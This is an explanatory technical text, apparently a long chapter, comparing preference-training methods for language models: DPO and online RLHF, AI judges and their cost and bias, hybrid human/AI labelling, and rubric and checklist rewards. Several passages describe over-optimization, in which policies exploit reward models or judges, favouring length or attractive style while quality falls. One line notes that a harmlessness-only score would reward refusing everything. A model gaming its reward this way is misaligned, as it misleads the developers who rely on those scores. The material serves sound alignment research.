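RLHF rules out that policy because the KL penalty applies to the answers the policy writes. The penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never writes. If the reference model wrote the nonsense letter once in a thousand times and $\beta$ were 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.6 points of reward. That would make the policy less likely to write the letter, unless the reward model mistakenly gave the letter a high score.

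*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only with global coverage, which roughly means that the data represent every answer a policy could produce. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, roughly of the answers that policies close to the reference model would produce. The paper proposes a compromise called HyPO, which trains on stored comparisons as DPO does but calculates a KL penalty on newly generated answers, which the developer does not need to label or score.

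Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. In earlier experiments, adding this kind of penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap. SimPO, which has no reference model, also performs well on several benchmarks.

In their own experiment, they trained small models to summarise forum posts, using the DPO loss both offline and online. The offline model learned directly from human comparisons. For the online model, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new training pair. The online model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the number of human comparisons. Online training needed no additional human labels, so the improvement did not add to the labelling cost.

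This is surprising because Swamy and colleagues also prove that both methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, provided the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences. They attribute the difference to the generation-verification gap, meaning that the rule for judging summaries is simpler than the rule for writing them. The reward model learns the simpler rule, and online training then searches only for policies that do well under it, while DPO has to learn the harder rule directly.

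They tested several other explanations:

- If online training worked simply by providing more examples, adding prompts should have helped. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models benefited from more varied data than DPO can use, the advantage should have disappeared when one model wrote all the answers. Online training still improved the DPO model.
- If judging were as complex as writing, small reward models should have been worse at choosing summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy did about as well as ones of the same size.

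The strongest evidence comes from two tasks on which Swamy and colleagues expected the online advantage to disappear. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which are not much harder to write than to judge. Online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with one human-written summary. Judging a summary then required knowing the human version, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online training did not improve the results, but further offline training did, so the models had not already reached the maximum score.

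The two-word result also fits the coverage explanation, because a dataset can cover a larger share of the possible answers when they are short. The word-overlap result is clearer evidence for the generation-verification gap. Both explanations could be partly right, and both imply that online training would have a large advantage on condolence letters, which are easier to judge than to write and can vary in many ways. Swamy and colleagues predict that the advantage will grow on tasks that require longer planning, but they tested only summaries.

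Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, describe the effect on label costs in a simplified mathematical setting. With $n$ comparisons, and with $\beta$ suitably chosen for DPO, the part of the error that comes from having limited data behaves roughly as follows:

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \sqrt{\frac{d_P}{n}}$$

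Here $d_R$ is the number of quantities needed to describe the reward, and $d_P$ is the number needed to describe the policy. If the policy needs four times as many, DPO needs about four times as many labels to reach the same error. A developer would have to buy 200,000 labels instead of 50,000, which would cost at least $150,000 more. That is far more than DPO saves in computing on a small model.

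DPO can also do better than RLHF when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. RLHF then has an error that more labels cannot remove, and Nika and colleagues show that DPO can avoid it with a suitable choice of $\beta$. Their proofs assume linear rewards and similarly simple policies, so they indicate which factors matter but do not predict how many labels a language model needs.

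### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but too much training can still make the answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

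Win rates rose as the models moved away from the reference model, then peaked and fell. The curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. When $\beta$ was low, which let the model move far from the reference, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. A developer who had bought 50,000 labels at $1 each would have spent at least $37,500 on labels that made such a model worse.

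The smallest model, with one billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was more robust. IPO was less prone to deterioration than DPO and SLiC. Correcting for length did not eliminate the deterioration, so the models were not just learning to write longer summaries.

The developer cannot tell from the training loss when the model's quality peaks. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the loss and the win rate, or between how accurately DPO's implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the model's summaries were. People or an AI therefore have to judge answers from several stages of training. Comparing 500 answers from each of four saved versions of the model against a fixed set of answers would cost $2,000 to $20,000 with human judges, or less than $20 with an AI judge.

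These experiments also help explain when likelihood displacement does harm. The average probability of the preferred summaries fell both while win rates were rising and after win rates peaked, so a drop in that probability alone is not a reason to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization to the fact that many policies fit the same comparison labels, including some that favour poor answers outside the dataset. Developers can limit how far the policy moves, but choosing the limit is difficult. Lambert notes that the dataset and $\beta$ determine how far DPO eventually moves the policy, whereas some online methods adjust the penalty during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a version of DPO with an adaptive penalty, which reached a higher peak than the original.

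### How developers use DPO

Developers still used DPO in several models released in the second half of 2025, usually as one stage among several. Lambert gives four examples:

| Model | Developer | How it used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | Hugging Face | After supervised fine-tuning, on answers with written-out reasoning |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | After supervised fine-tuning, on answers with written-out reasoning |
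| LFM2 | Liquid AI | On partly refreshed answers, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | Combined with a loss for single answers, on data scored by a reward model |

LFM2's developers chose a compromise similar to Lanchantin's, replacing some answers without running a fully online loop. Nemotron 3's training was offline but still used a reward model to prepare the data. Both approaches save less than basic DPO would.

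Olmo 3's developers paired answers from a large Qwen3 model with answers from a very small one, so they needed neither fresh answers nor a judge. They relied on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025), that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either one.

Training on preference pairs can improve a model even when weaker models wrote both responses. Suppose a model already writes better condolence letters than two smaller models, one of which offers practical help more often than the other. Copying the better small model's letters could make the larger model worse. Training it to prefer those letters to the other small model's pushes it to offer practical help more often, and it may end up doing so more than either small model. Geng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs from models with three billion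 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score roughly matched that of Tulu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to supply preferences. Most of the benchmarks had checkable answers, so the result is weaker evidence about tone or tact.

Such pairs cost little. Writing 50,000 answers of 500 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Even at a twentieth of the GPU speed assumed earlier for scoring answers, this would cost about $45, and the small model's answers would cost about $1. Human labels for the same pairs would cost at least $50,000. But the method works only where the larger model is better. If both models flatter the user, or if the larger one flatters more, training on the pairs will not teach the policy to stop.

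The Olmo 3 approach also seems to conflict with the evidence for fresh answers, since its answers come from two Qwen3 models and not from the model in training. Lambert says including some of the model's own answers helps, as his team found with Tulu 3. A clear difference in quality between the paired answers may partly make up for not having the model's own, but the experiments described here do not compare the two directly.

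Lambert concludes that DPO leads to a "good/solid model, but not to the best". He thinks most leading developers have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models, and that DPO is most useful in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many other models. He offers this as a hypothesis, though one informed by his use of DPO in several major open models. Lanchantin's results suggest that DPO's limit comes mainly from training on fixed answers, since DPO did about as well as GRPO when trained on newly generated ones.

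## Replacing human labellers with AI judges

Google researchers compared cheap AI labels with human ones directly and found that the AI labels can train a model about as well. But an AI judge's mistakes are systematic, so buying more of its labels does not correct them. Some projects therefore pay people to label only the pairs where a human judgement helps most.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

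In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) prompted PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, with instructions, a text, two answers numbered 1 and 2, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They then read the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token.

The order of the answers affects which one the AI judge prefers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position again, and so preferred a different answer, for 18% of pairs, compared with 56% for the smallest version. In these cases the largest model nearly always chose the answer shown first, and the smallest nearly always chose the second. To cancel this position bias, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

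Suppose the judge gives the condolence letter with a practical offer an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and a 50% chance when it comes second. The average is 65%, and the label records that figure instead of a plain win. A reward model trained on this label has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.65\,\log\sigma(d) - 0.35\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the gap between its scores for the two letters. The loss is lowest when $d$ is 0.62, because $\sigma(0.62)$ is 0.65. With a plain win as the label, a wider gap would always lower the loss. The AI label therefore keeps a measure of doubt, which many developers throw away when they reduce human ratings to a win or a loss.

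Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing between summaries slightly raised its agreement with human labels, from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. Including eight worked examples in the prompt lowered agreement to 69.8%, and averaging 16 randomly varied explanations lowered it to as little as 72.8%. The judge's size mattered far more than the prompt, since the smallest PaLM 2 matched human labels on only 62.7% of pairs.

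The largest judge agrees with human labellers about as often as they agree with each other, which is on 73% to 77% of pairs in this dataset. This comparison overstates its performance, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs for which the human labeller had felt confident.

### The price of an AI label

Lambert puts the price of a label from a leading model at under $0.01 in 2026, so the 50,000 comparisons budgeted earlier would cost less than $500 instead of $50,000 to $500,000.

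Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human label cost $0.67, about 11 times as much as an AI label at $0.06. They based the AI figure on two runs of GPT-4, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, and the human figure on the per-word price of Google's labelling service. On Lambert's figures, a human label now costs at least 100 times as much as an AI one. Neither AI price includes the work of writing and testing the judge's prompt.

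An AI judge also removes the wait for labels. During training, it could label the 48,000 pairs in Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO run for less than $480. If the judge's instructions are wrong, the developer can rewrite them and relabel the pairs for a similar sum.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), which Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF. The method starts with a constitution, a list of written principles for judging answers, and uses it twice.

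The first use produces examples for the model to imitate. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. It then repeats this with other principles. Suppose the first draft of a condolence letter remarks that the father should have given up smoking. A principle about being considerate would prompt the model to notice the remark and remove it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the original prompts and the final answers.

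In the second use, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge decides which one better follows a principle from the list. These preference labels train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

The AI labels covered only harmlessness, and people still labelled helpfulness. As Lee and colleagues point out, the project trained its reward model on a mixture of the two and never compared AI labels directly with human ones. It therefore showed that AI labels could be useful, but not that they could replace human labels.

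Anthropic published the principles behind its Claude models in 2023. In January 2026 it replaced them with a much longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic said Claude uses this document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. They took existing human comparisons, about 92,000 for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue, and had the largest PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models all started from the smallest PaLM 2.

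Three human raters ranked each set of answers without knowing which model had written which. The table gives the win rates and estimates of what they would have been if the answers had been equally long. "SFT" is the starting model, before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
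| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Neither source of labels had a statistically significant advantage on these two tasks. Both made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human ones. More than half of the apparent improvement in summaries came from this extra length, and replacing people with this judge left the problem about the same.

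On harmless dialogue, raters marked 88% of answers as harmless for the model trained with AI labels, compared with 76% for the model trained with human labels and 64% for the starting model. The advantage is clear, but raters judged only harmlessness, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

The reward models trained on AI labels correctly predicted 74.2% of human choices for summaries and 67.8% for helpful dialogue, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for those trained on human labels. Yet the resulting policies were about equally good, which is further evidence that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. When the researchers read some of the summaries, they found that those from the policy trained on human labels sometimes contained invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while those from the policy trained on AI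 labels sometimes contained run-on sentences. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Smaller judges and direct scores

The judge in these tests was much larger than the policy, so some of the improvement could have come from a strong model teaching a weak one. To check this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's in 68% of comparisons. After adjusting for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large judge. A developer may not need a stronger model to benefit from AI labels, at least when the starting model has had no preference training.

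They also tried removing the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $i$. If the judge divides its probability equally between 7 and 8, the answer scores 7.5. The researchers then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1.

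On summaries, direct scoring won 74% of comparisons with the starting model, or 65% after adjusting for length. It also won 60% of comparisons with the version that used the same small judge to train a reward model, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model copies the judge imperfectly and becomes out of date as the policy changes, whereas the judge can assess whatever the policy writes.

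For helpful dialogue, the same model served as the judge and the starting policy, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy in 66% of comparisons. The experiment was a single run and did not test a model judging its own answers over repeated rounds.

Direct scoring runs the judge on every answer. Scoring the 256,000 answers in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage this way would cost up to $2,560, at just under a cent each, compared with a few dollars to score them with a reward model that the developer had already trained.

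### How far these results carry over

PaLM 2 is an old model, and the experiment used its smallest version for the policies and summaries of only a sentence or two. AI judges have improved greatly since then and human raters have not, which should favour AI labels. But policies have improved too, which makes judging harder, because it is more difficult to choose between two good condolence letters than to tell a clumsy one from a decent one.

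In *RLTHF*, a Microsoft project, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) partly repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with DPO on the same human summary comparisons and on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those of a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

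| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| Original human labels | 59.4% | 51.0% |
| Human labels after correction | 60.2% | 55.7% |

GPT-4o's labels again did about as well as the original human ones on summaries. On dialogue, neither set of labels improved the model much, so their similar scores are weak evidence that one can replace the other. The human labels did better after the researchers trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions. A developer may therefore gain more from correcting its human labels than from choosing between people and an AI judge.

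Large developers still buy human comparisons. Lambert writes that academic studies find AI labels comparable to human ones, but that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He suggests that human labels might give finer control over a model's personality or its behavior in a real product, but says nobody has studied this. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expect to add human feedback as a project grows. Lee and colleagues are more cautious about medicine, law and employment, where they think trained human experts should remain the standard.

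### The mistakes that AI judges repeat

Lambert notes that language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. This self-preference matters when the judge and the policy come from the same family. If a judge favours letters that open with a quotation because it writes that way itself, it will reward every policy that does the same. A developer can use a judge from another company, or several judges, but they may still all favour long and tidy answers.

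Several groups have built models specifically for judging, including Shepherd and Prometheus, but few published training recipes use them. Lambert thinks a special judge is generally unnecessary because developers already train leading models extensively to judge. The exception is a task that depends on private information, such as a company's rules for writing to customers.

Reward models can also learn to confuse presentation with quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured this with RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies their style. A leading 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 80% of the time when the styles matched, but only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The accuracy of the team's own eight-billion-parameter model fell only from 95% to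 86.5%, so better training data can greatly reduce the problem.

Over-optimization makes such repeated mistakes more harmful than the average error rate suggests. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that errors rare in the labels can become common in the policy's output.

### Why more labels cure noise but not bias

A formula shows why Lambert's distinction between noisy human labels and biased AI ones matters. If each label has bias $b$ (an error that points the same way every time) and noise, or random error, of typical size $s$, the typical error of an average over $n$ labels is

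$$\text{error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

Suppose raters score how much better a short, warm condolence letter is than a long, padded one, and the true average among people is 1 point. In this example, human scores are unbiased but have a random error of 3 points. The AI judge's scores have a random error of only 1 point, but also a constant bias of 1.5 points in favour of the longer letter.

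| Number of labels | Typical error with human labels | Typical error with AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.50 |

A single AI label is more accurate than a single human label, but the average of ten human labels is better than the average of ten AI labels. The AI average settles at −0.5, which favours the wrong letter, and more AI labels only make that result look more certain.

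One dollar buys one human label, with an error of 3, or at least 100 AI labels, with an error of 1.5. Ten dollars buys ten human labels, which reduce the error to 0.95, or at least 1,000 AI labels, which leave it at 1.5. AI labels are therefore the better purchase on a very small budget, but buying more of them won't bring the error much below 1.5. Real human labellers have biases too, including a preference for flattery, so the error of their labels would also level off somewhere above zero.

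Lee and colleagues' small judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, yet a reward model trained on its labels predicted 66.4% of human choices. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, but a reward model can be more accurate than its labels if some of their errors are random, because training averages those errors out. Training on the same labels cannot correct a preference that the judge applies consistently.

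### When AI judges also mark the results

AI judges are used even more for testing models than for training them. Lambert expects this to continue, because far more people evaluate models than train them, and human evaluation would be too slow and expensive at that scale. AI judges also produced most of the conversation scores in the earlier experiments on DPO and reinforcement learning.

An AI judge's scores can mislead when the judge shares the biases of the training labels. Xu and colleagues tried to limit this by using a Claude model to test policies trained on GPT labels, and by asking it to favour concise answers. Lee and colleagues used human raters for their main results, so their findings are stronger evidence than most about what people prefer.

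A developer that trains entirely on AI labels can still use people for the final test. Having people compare 500 pairs of answers would cost more than generating 50,000 AI training labels, but it would independently check whether the AI judge's choices match people's.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Combining human and AI labels should help if they have different faults, but pooling them is not enough. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) argues that adding a few human comparisons to a large set of AI ones does not generally correct the AI's bias and may reinforce it. With 1,000 human labels and 49,000 AI labels, the reward model learns mostly from the judge. The paper proposes DB-DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for systematic differences between the judge's preferences and people's.

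Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from combining AI and human labels. A policy trained on both beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons, against 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the AI and human labels covered the same pairs, and the researchers did not test a much larger set of AI labels.

A more selective approach sends each pair to whichever source, human or AI, is likely to label it better. In *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs. They trained reward models on many mixtures of the two, with one label per pair, and scored each model on the benchmark RewardBench. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the kinds of pair given human labels in the mixture. A developer can use the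 formula to compare many possible mixtures without training a reward model on each.

The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and scored higher than human labels alone. For 50,000 comparisons, that would be 18,500 human labels costing $18,500 to $185,000, plus AI labels costing less than $315. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI. A developer might therefore have a person label drafts of the letter to a colleague whose father died by suicide, and have the AI judge label drafts of an ordinary thank-you note.

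Two features of the experiment weaken the result. The researchers chose the mixture for its predicted RewardBench score and then tested it on RewardBench, which is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. They also needed both kinds of label for every pair to build the formula, so a developer saves money only if the formula works on new data. But they did find similar patterns on several other datasets.

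### Matching human labels with 6% of the work

Xu and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), looks for the AI judge's probable mistakes. It works in rounds:

1. An AI judge labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. Where it strongly agrees with a label, the method keeps the label. Where it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label without consulting anyone.
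3. People label a batch of the remaining pairs on which the reward model and the AI label agree least.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the most reliable AI labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times so that the AI labels do not drown it out.

The idea relies on most of the judge's labels being right. A reward model learns the common pattern first, so labels that break the pattern are more likely to be mistakes. But if the judge consistently overrates long letters, that preference becomes part of the pattern, and the resulting errors may not stand out. The researchers therefore also ask people to check a small sample of the labels that look most reliable.

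The researchers ran the rounds on a quarter of the data. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. Six rounds on the dialogue data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and the model then relabelled all 161,000 pairs for DPO. On summaries, seven rounds raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on dialogue | Win rate on summaries |
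|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on 6–7% of pairs chosen by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of pairs evidently mattered, since the same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. The method also needed some human labels, because without any, the reward model's accuracy stayed at about 75% for five rounds.

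But when the method called for a human label, the researchers looked it up in the existing dataset instead of collecting a new one. They used the corrected labels described earlier. The correction had required all the original human labels, and it reversed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. It also made the labels unusually consistent. A reward model could predict about 90% of them, whereas InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

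Real people would make more mistakes, especially on the difficult pairs that RLTHF selects, and would probably take longer over each. The 6% figure is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast. At $1 per label, labelling only 6% of the pairs would cut the cost of the dialogue labels from $161,000 to about $9,700. Even if a developer had to label three times as many pairs to get the same result, it would still save more than 80%.

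### Using human labels to guide the judge

People can also improve the labels on pairs they never see. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did this for Skywork-Reward-V2, the free reward model that came first in Malik and colleagues' comparison. They started with 40 million public preference pairs, nearly all containing AI-written text, and kept about 26 million.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of preference pairs, and the team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by AI. When the reward model got a human-checked pair wrong, the team searched the public data for up to eight similar pairs. AI judges labelled these, with examples of similar human-checked pairs in the prompt. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the rest of the public data without further human help.

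To measure what people contributed, Liu and colleagues ran one round in several ways and averaged the reward model's scores on several benchmarks. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-checked pairs added 0.9 points. The difference grew over eight rounds, with the full method reaching 83 points and a version without human guidance levelling off at 74 to 75.

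The gain from human labels depended on their quality. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Guidelines written for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and access to search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. Quick, unaided human labels were therefore only slightly more useful than AI labels, while careful ones were much harder to replace.

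The team also measured how often each method's labels matched its own carefully checked ones. It separated objective pairs, such as those on questions of fact, from subjective ones.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

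AI judges alone were 6 points behind unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points behind on subjective ones. This suggests that human judgement is most valuable on open-ended tasks such as the condolence letter, where a web search cannot show which response is better. The figures depend on treating the team's own labels as correct, which favours methods that use those labels as examples. The team also could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on all the data, so AI judges alone might do better now.

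The resulting reward model also produced better policies. Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against it, and the policy averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Training against the team's previous eight-billion-parameter reward model lowered the score to 31.6. Such benchmarks rely heavily on AI judges, but the new reward model also agreed with people on 81.2% of the pairs in an internal test, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o used as a judge.

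Fewer than 20 people labelled roughly 100,000 pairs over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, well below the usual price of a human label. Some labellers were the paper's authors, who worked without pay.

They suggest that a developer with $50,000 could spend half on 50,000 human-checked pairs at 50 cents each and half on 500,000 AI-labelled pairs at 5 cents each. At the usual $1 to $10 per human label, the human-checked pairs would cost $50,000 to $500,000 instead of $25,000. Human labels would then account for two-thirds to 95% of the total cost, despite being about a tenth of the data.

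## Scoring open-ended answers against written rubrics

Models trained on an AI judge's scores against a rubric, a written list of criteria, do better than models trained on the same judge's overall scores, especially when a request has several explicit requirements. But in a direct test on general conversation, a good reward model trained on comparisons did better than rubrics. A model can also learn to satisfy the criteria while its answers get worse.

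### Why rubrics spread in 2025

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks worked well for mathematics and code, and developers wanted to use it elsewhere. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get "nearly-verifiable" criteria for prompts without a verifiable answer. In one of his examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Half of the ten criteria are hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, and the rest are broader principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. A judge can count the artefacts, but whether the language stimulates curiosity still depends on the judge's taste.

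Earlier methods such as Constitutional AI applied the same broad principles to every prompt. *EvoRS* (2026) describes how later methods moved to criteria written for each task or prompt, and then to criteria that change during training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a generic list of criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than a list written for each prompt, because the generic list missed what particular prompts required.

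### From four criteria to a reward

A person or a model first writes the criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. The policy then writes several answers, and an AI judge marks whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An automatic check in mathematics is the special case with one criterion, a match with the known answer. The table applies the formula to two condolence letters.

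| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the father's death | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers specific practical help | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives no advice on how to grieve | 2 | No | Yes |
| Has fewer than 200 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 7/10 = 0.7 |

Each letter meets three criteria, so their ranking depends on the weights. If these two letters made up the whole group, GRPO would give A an advantage of 1 and B an advantage of −1. The criterion with the largest weight does not affect this result because both letters meet it.

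Adding up points can also give very different answers the same score. A short letter that mentions the death but offers no help and advises the colleague on how to grieve scores 0.5. So does a long letter that offers help and gives no advice but never mentions the death. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model like those exam designers use to estimate a pupil's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model accounts for how well each criterion separates the current answers. A four-billion-parameter policy trained with this method scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four sets of rubrics than with ordinary GRPO.

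A simpler alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. Fixed weights make it easier to see why an answer scored well, but they are hard to set.

### Rubrics against a judge's overall score

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts, and did the same with about 20,000 science prompts. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against rubrics that other OpenAI models had written from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each.

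On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, the medical model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, when trained with the best rubric method than when trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 scores. The method's advantage on a multiple-choice science test was up to 7%.

HealthBench also allowed them to compare different authors of rubrics. They trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

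| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

A model given a good answer wrote rubrics as useful as the clinicians'. The rubrics it wrote without one were barely better than showing the judge the reference answer. Expert knowledge still mattered, but it could come from an answer instead of a list of criteria.

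These scores probably overstate how well training with rubrics works, because HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The multiple-choice result does not have this problem, but it does not involve open-ended answers. The experiments also did not include a reward model trained on preferences, so they do not show whether rubrics can replace one.

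### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. For each of 130,000 real user requests, they gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answers of varying quality and had it write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. This worked better than writing the checklist from the request alone.

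The policy, a seven-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions, wrote two answers to each request. The large model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item 25 times, and the scores for each item were averaged. A program also scored items that could be checked exactly, such as whether the answer used a required word. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

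They also trained versions on pairs ranked by two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same large judge without a checklist. In the table, InFoBench and FollowBench test models on requests with several explicit requirements. The FollowBench figure is the share of requests for which the answer met every requirement. ArenaHard scores are adjusted for style, and AlpacaEval scores for length.

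| Source of the preference labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Judge with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Checklists were the only source of labels that improved every benchmark, and they clearly helped the judge. But Skywork scored higher on both chat benchmarks, which are closest to ordinary open-ended requests. A reward model trained on comparisons may have learned unwritten preferences as well as the kind of requirements a checklist can state, such as that a letter must mention the father and stay under 200 words.

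Checklists can help with style when the user specifies one. On FollowBench's style requests, they raised the share of fully satisfactory answers from 87.3% to 90.7%, compared with 88.0% for the reward model Skywork and 89.3% for the reward model ArmoRM. This gain may not carry over to requests that don't specify a style, such as most requests for a condolence letter.

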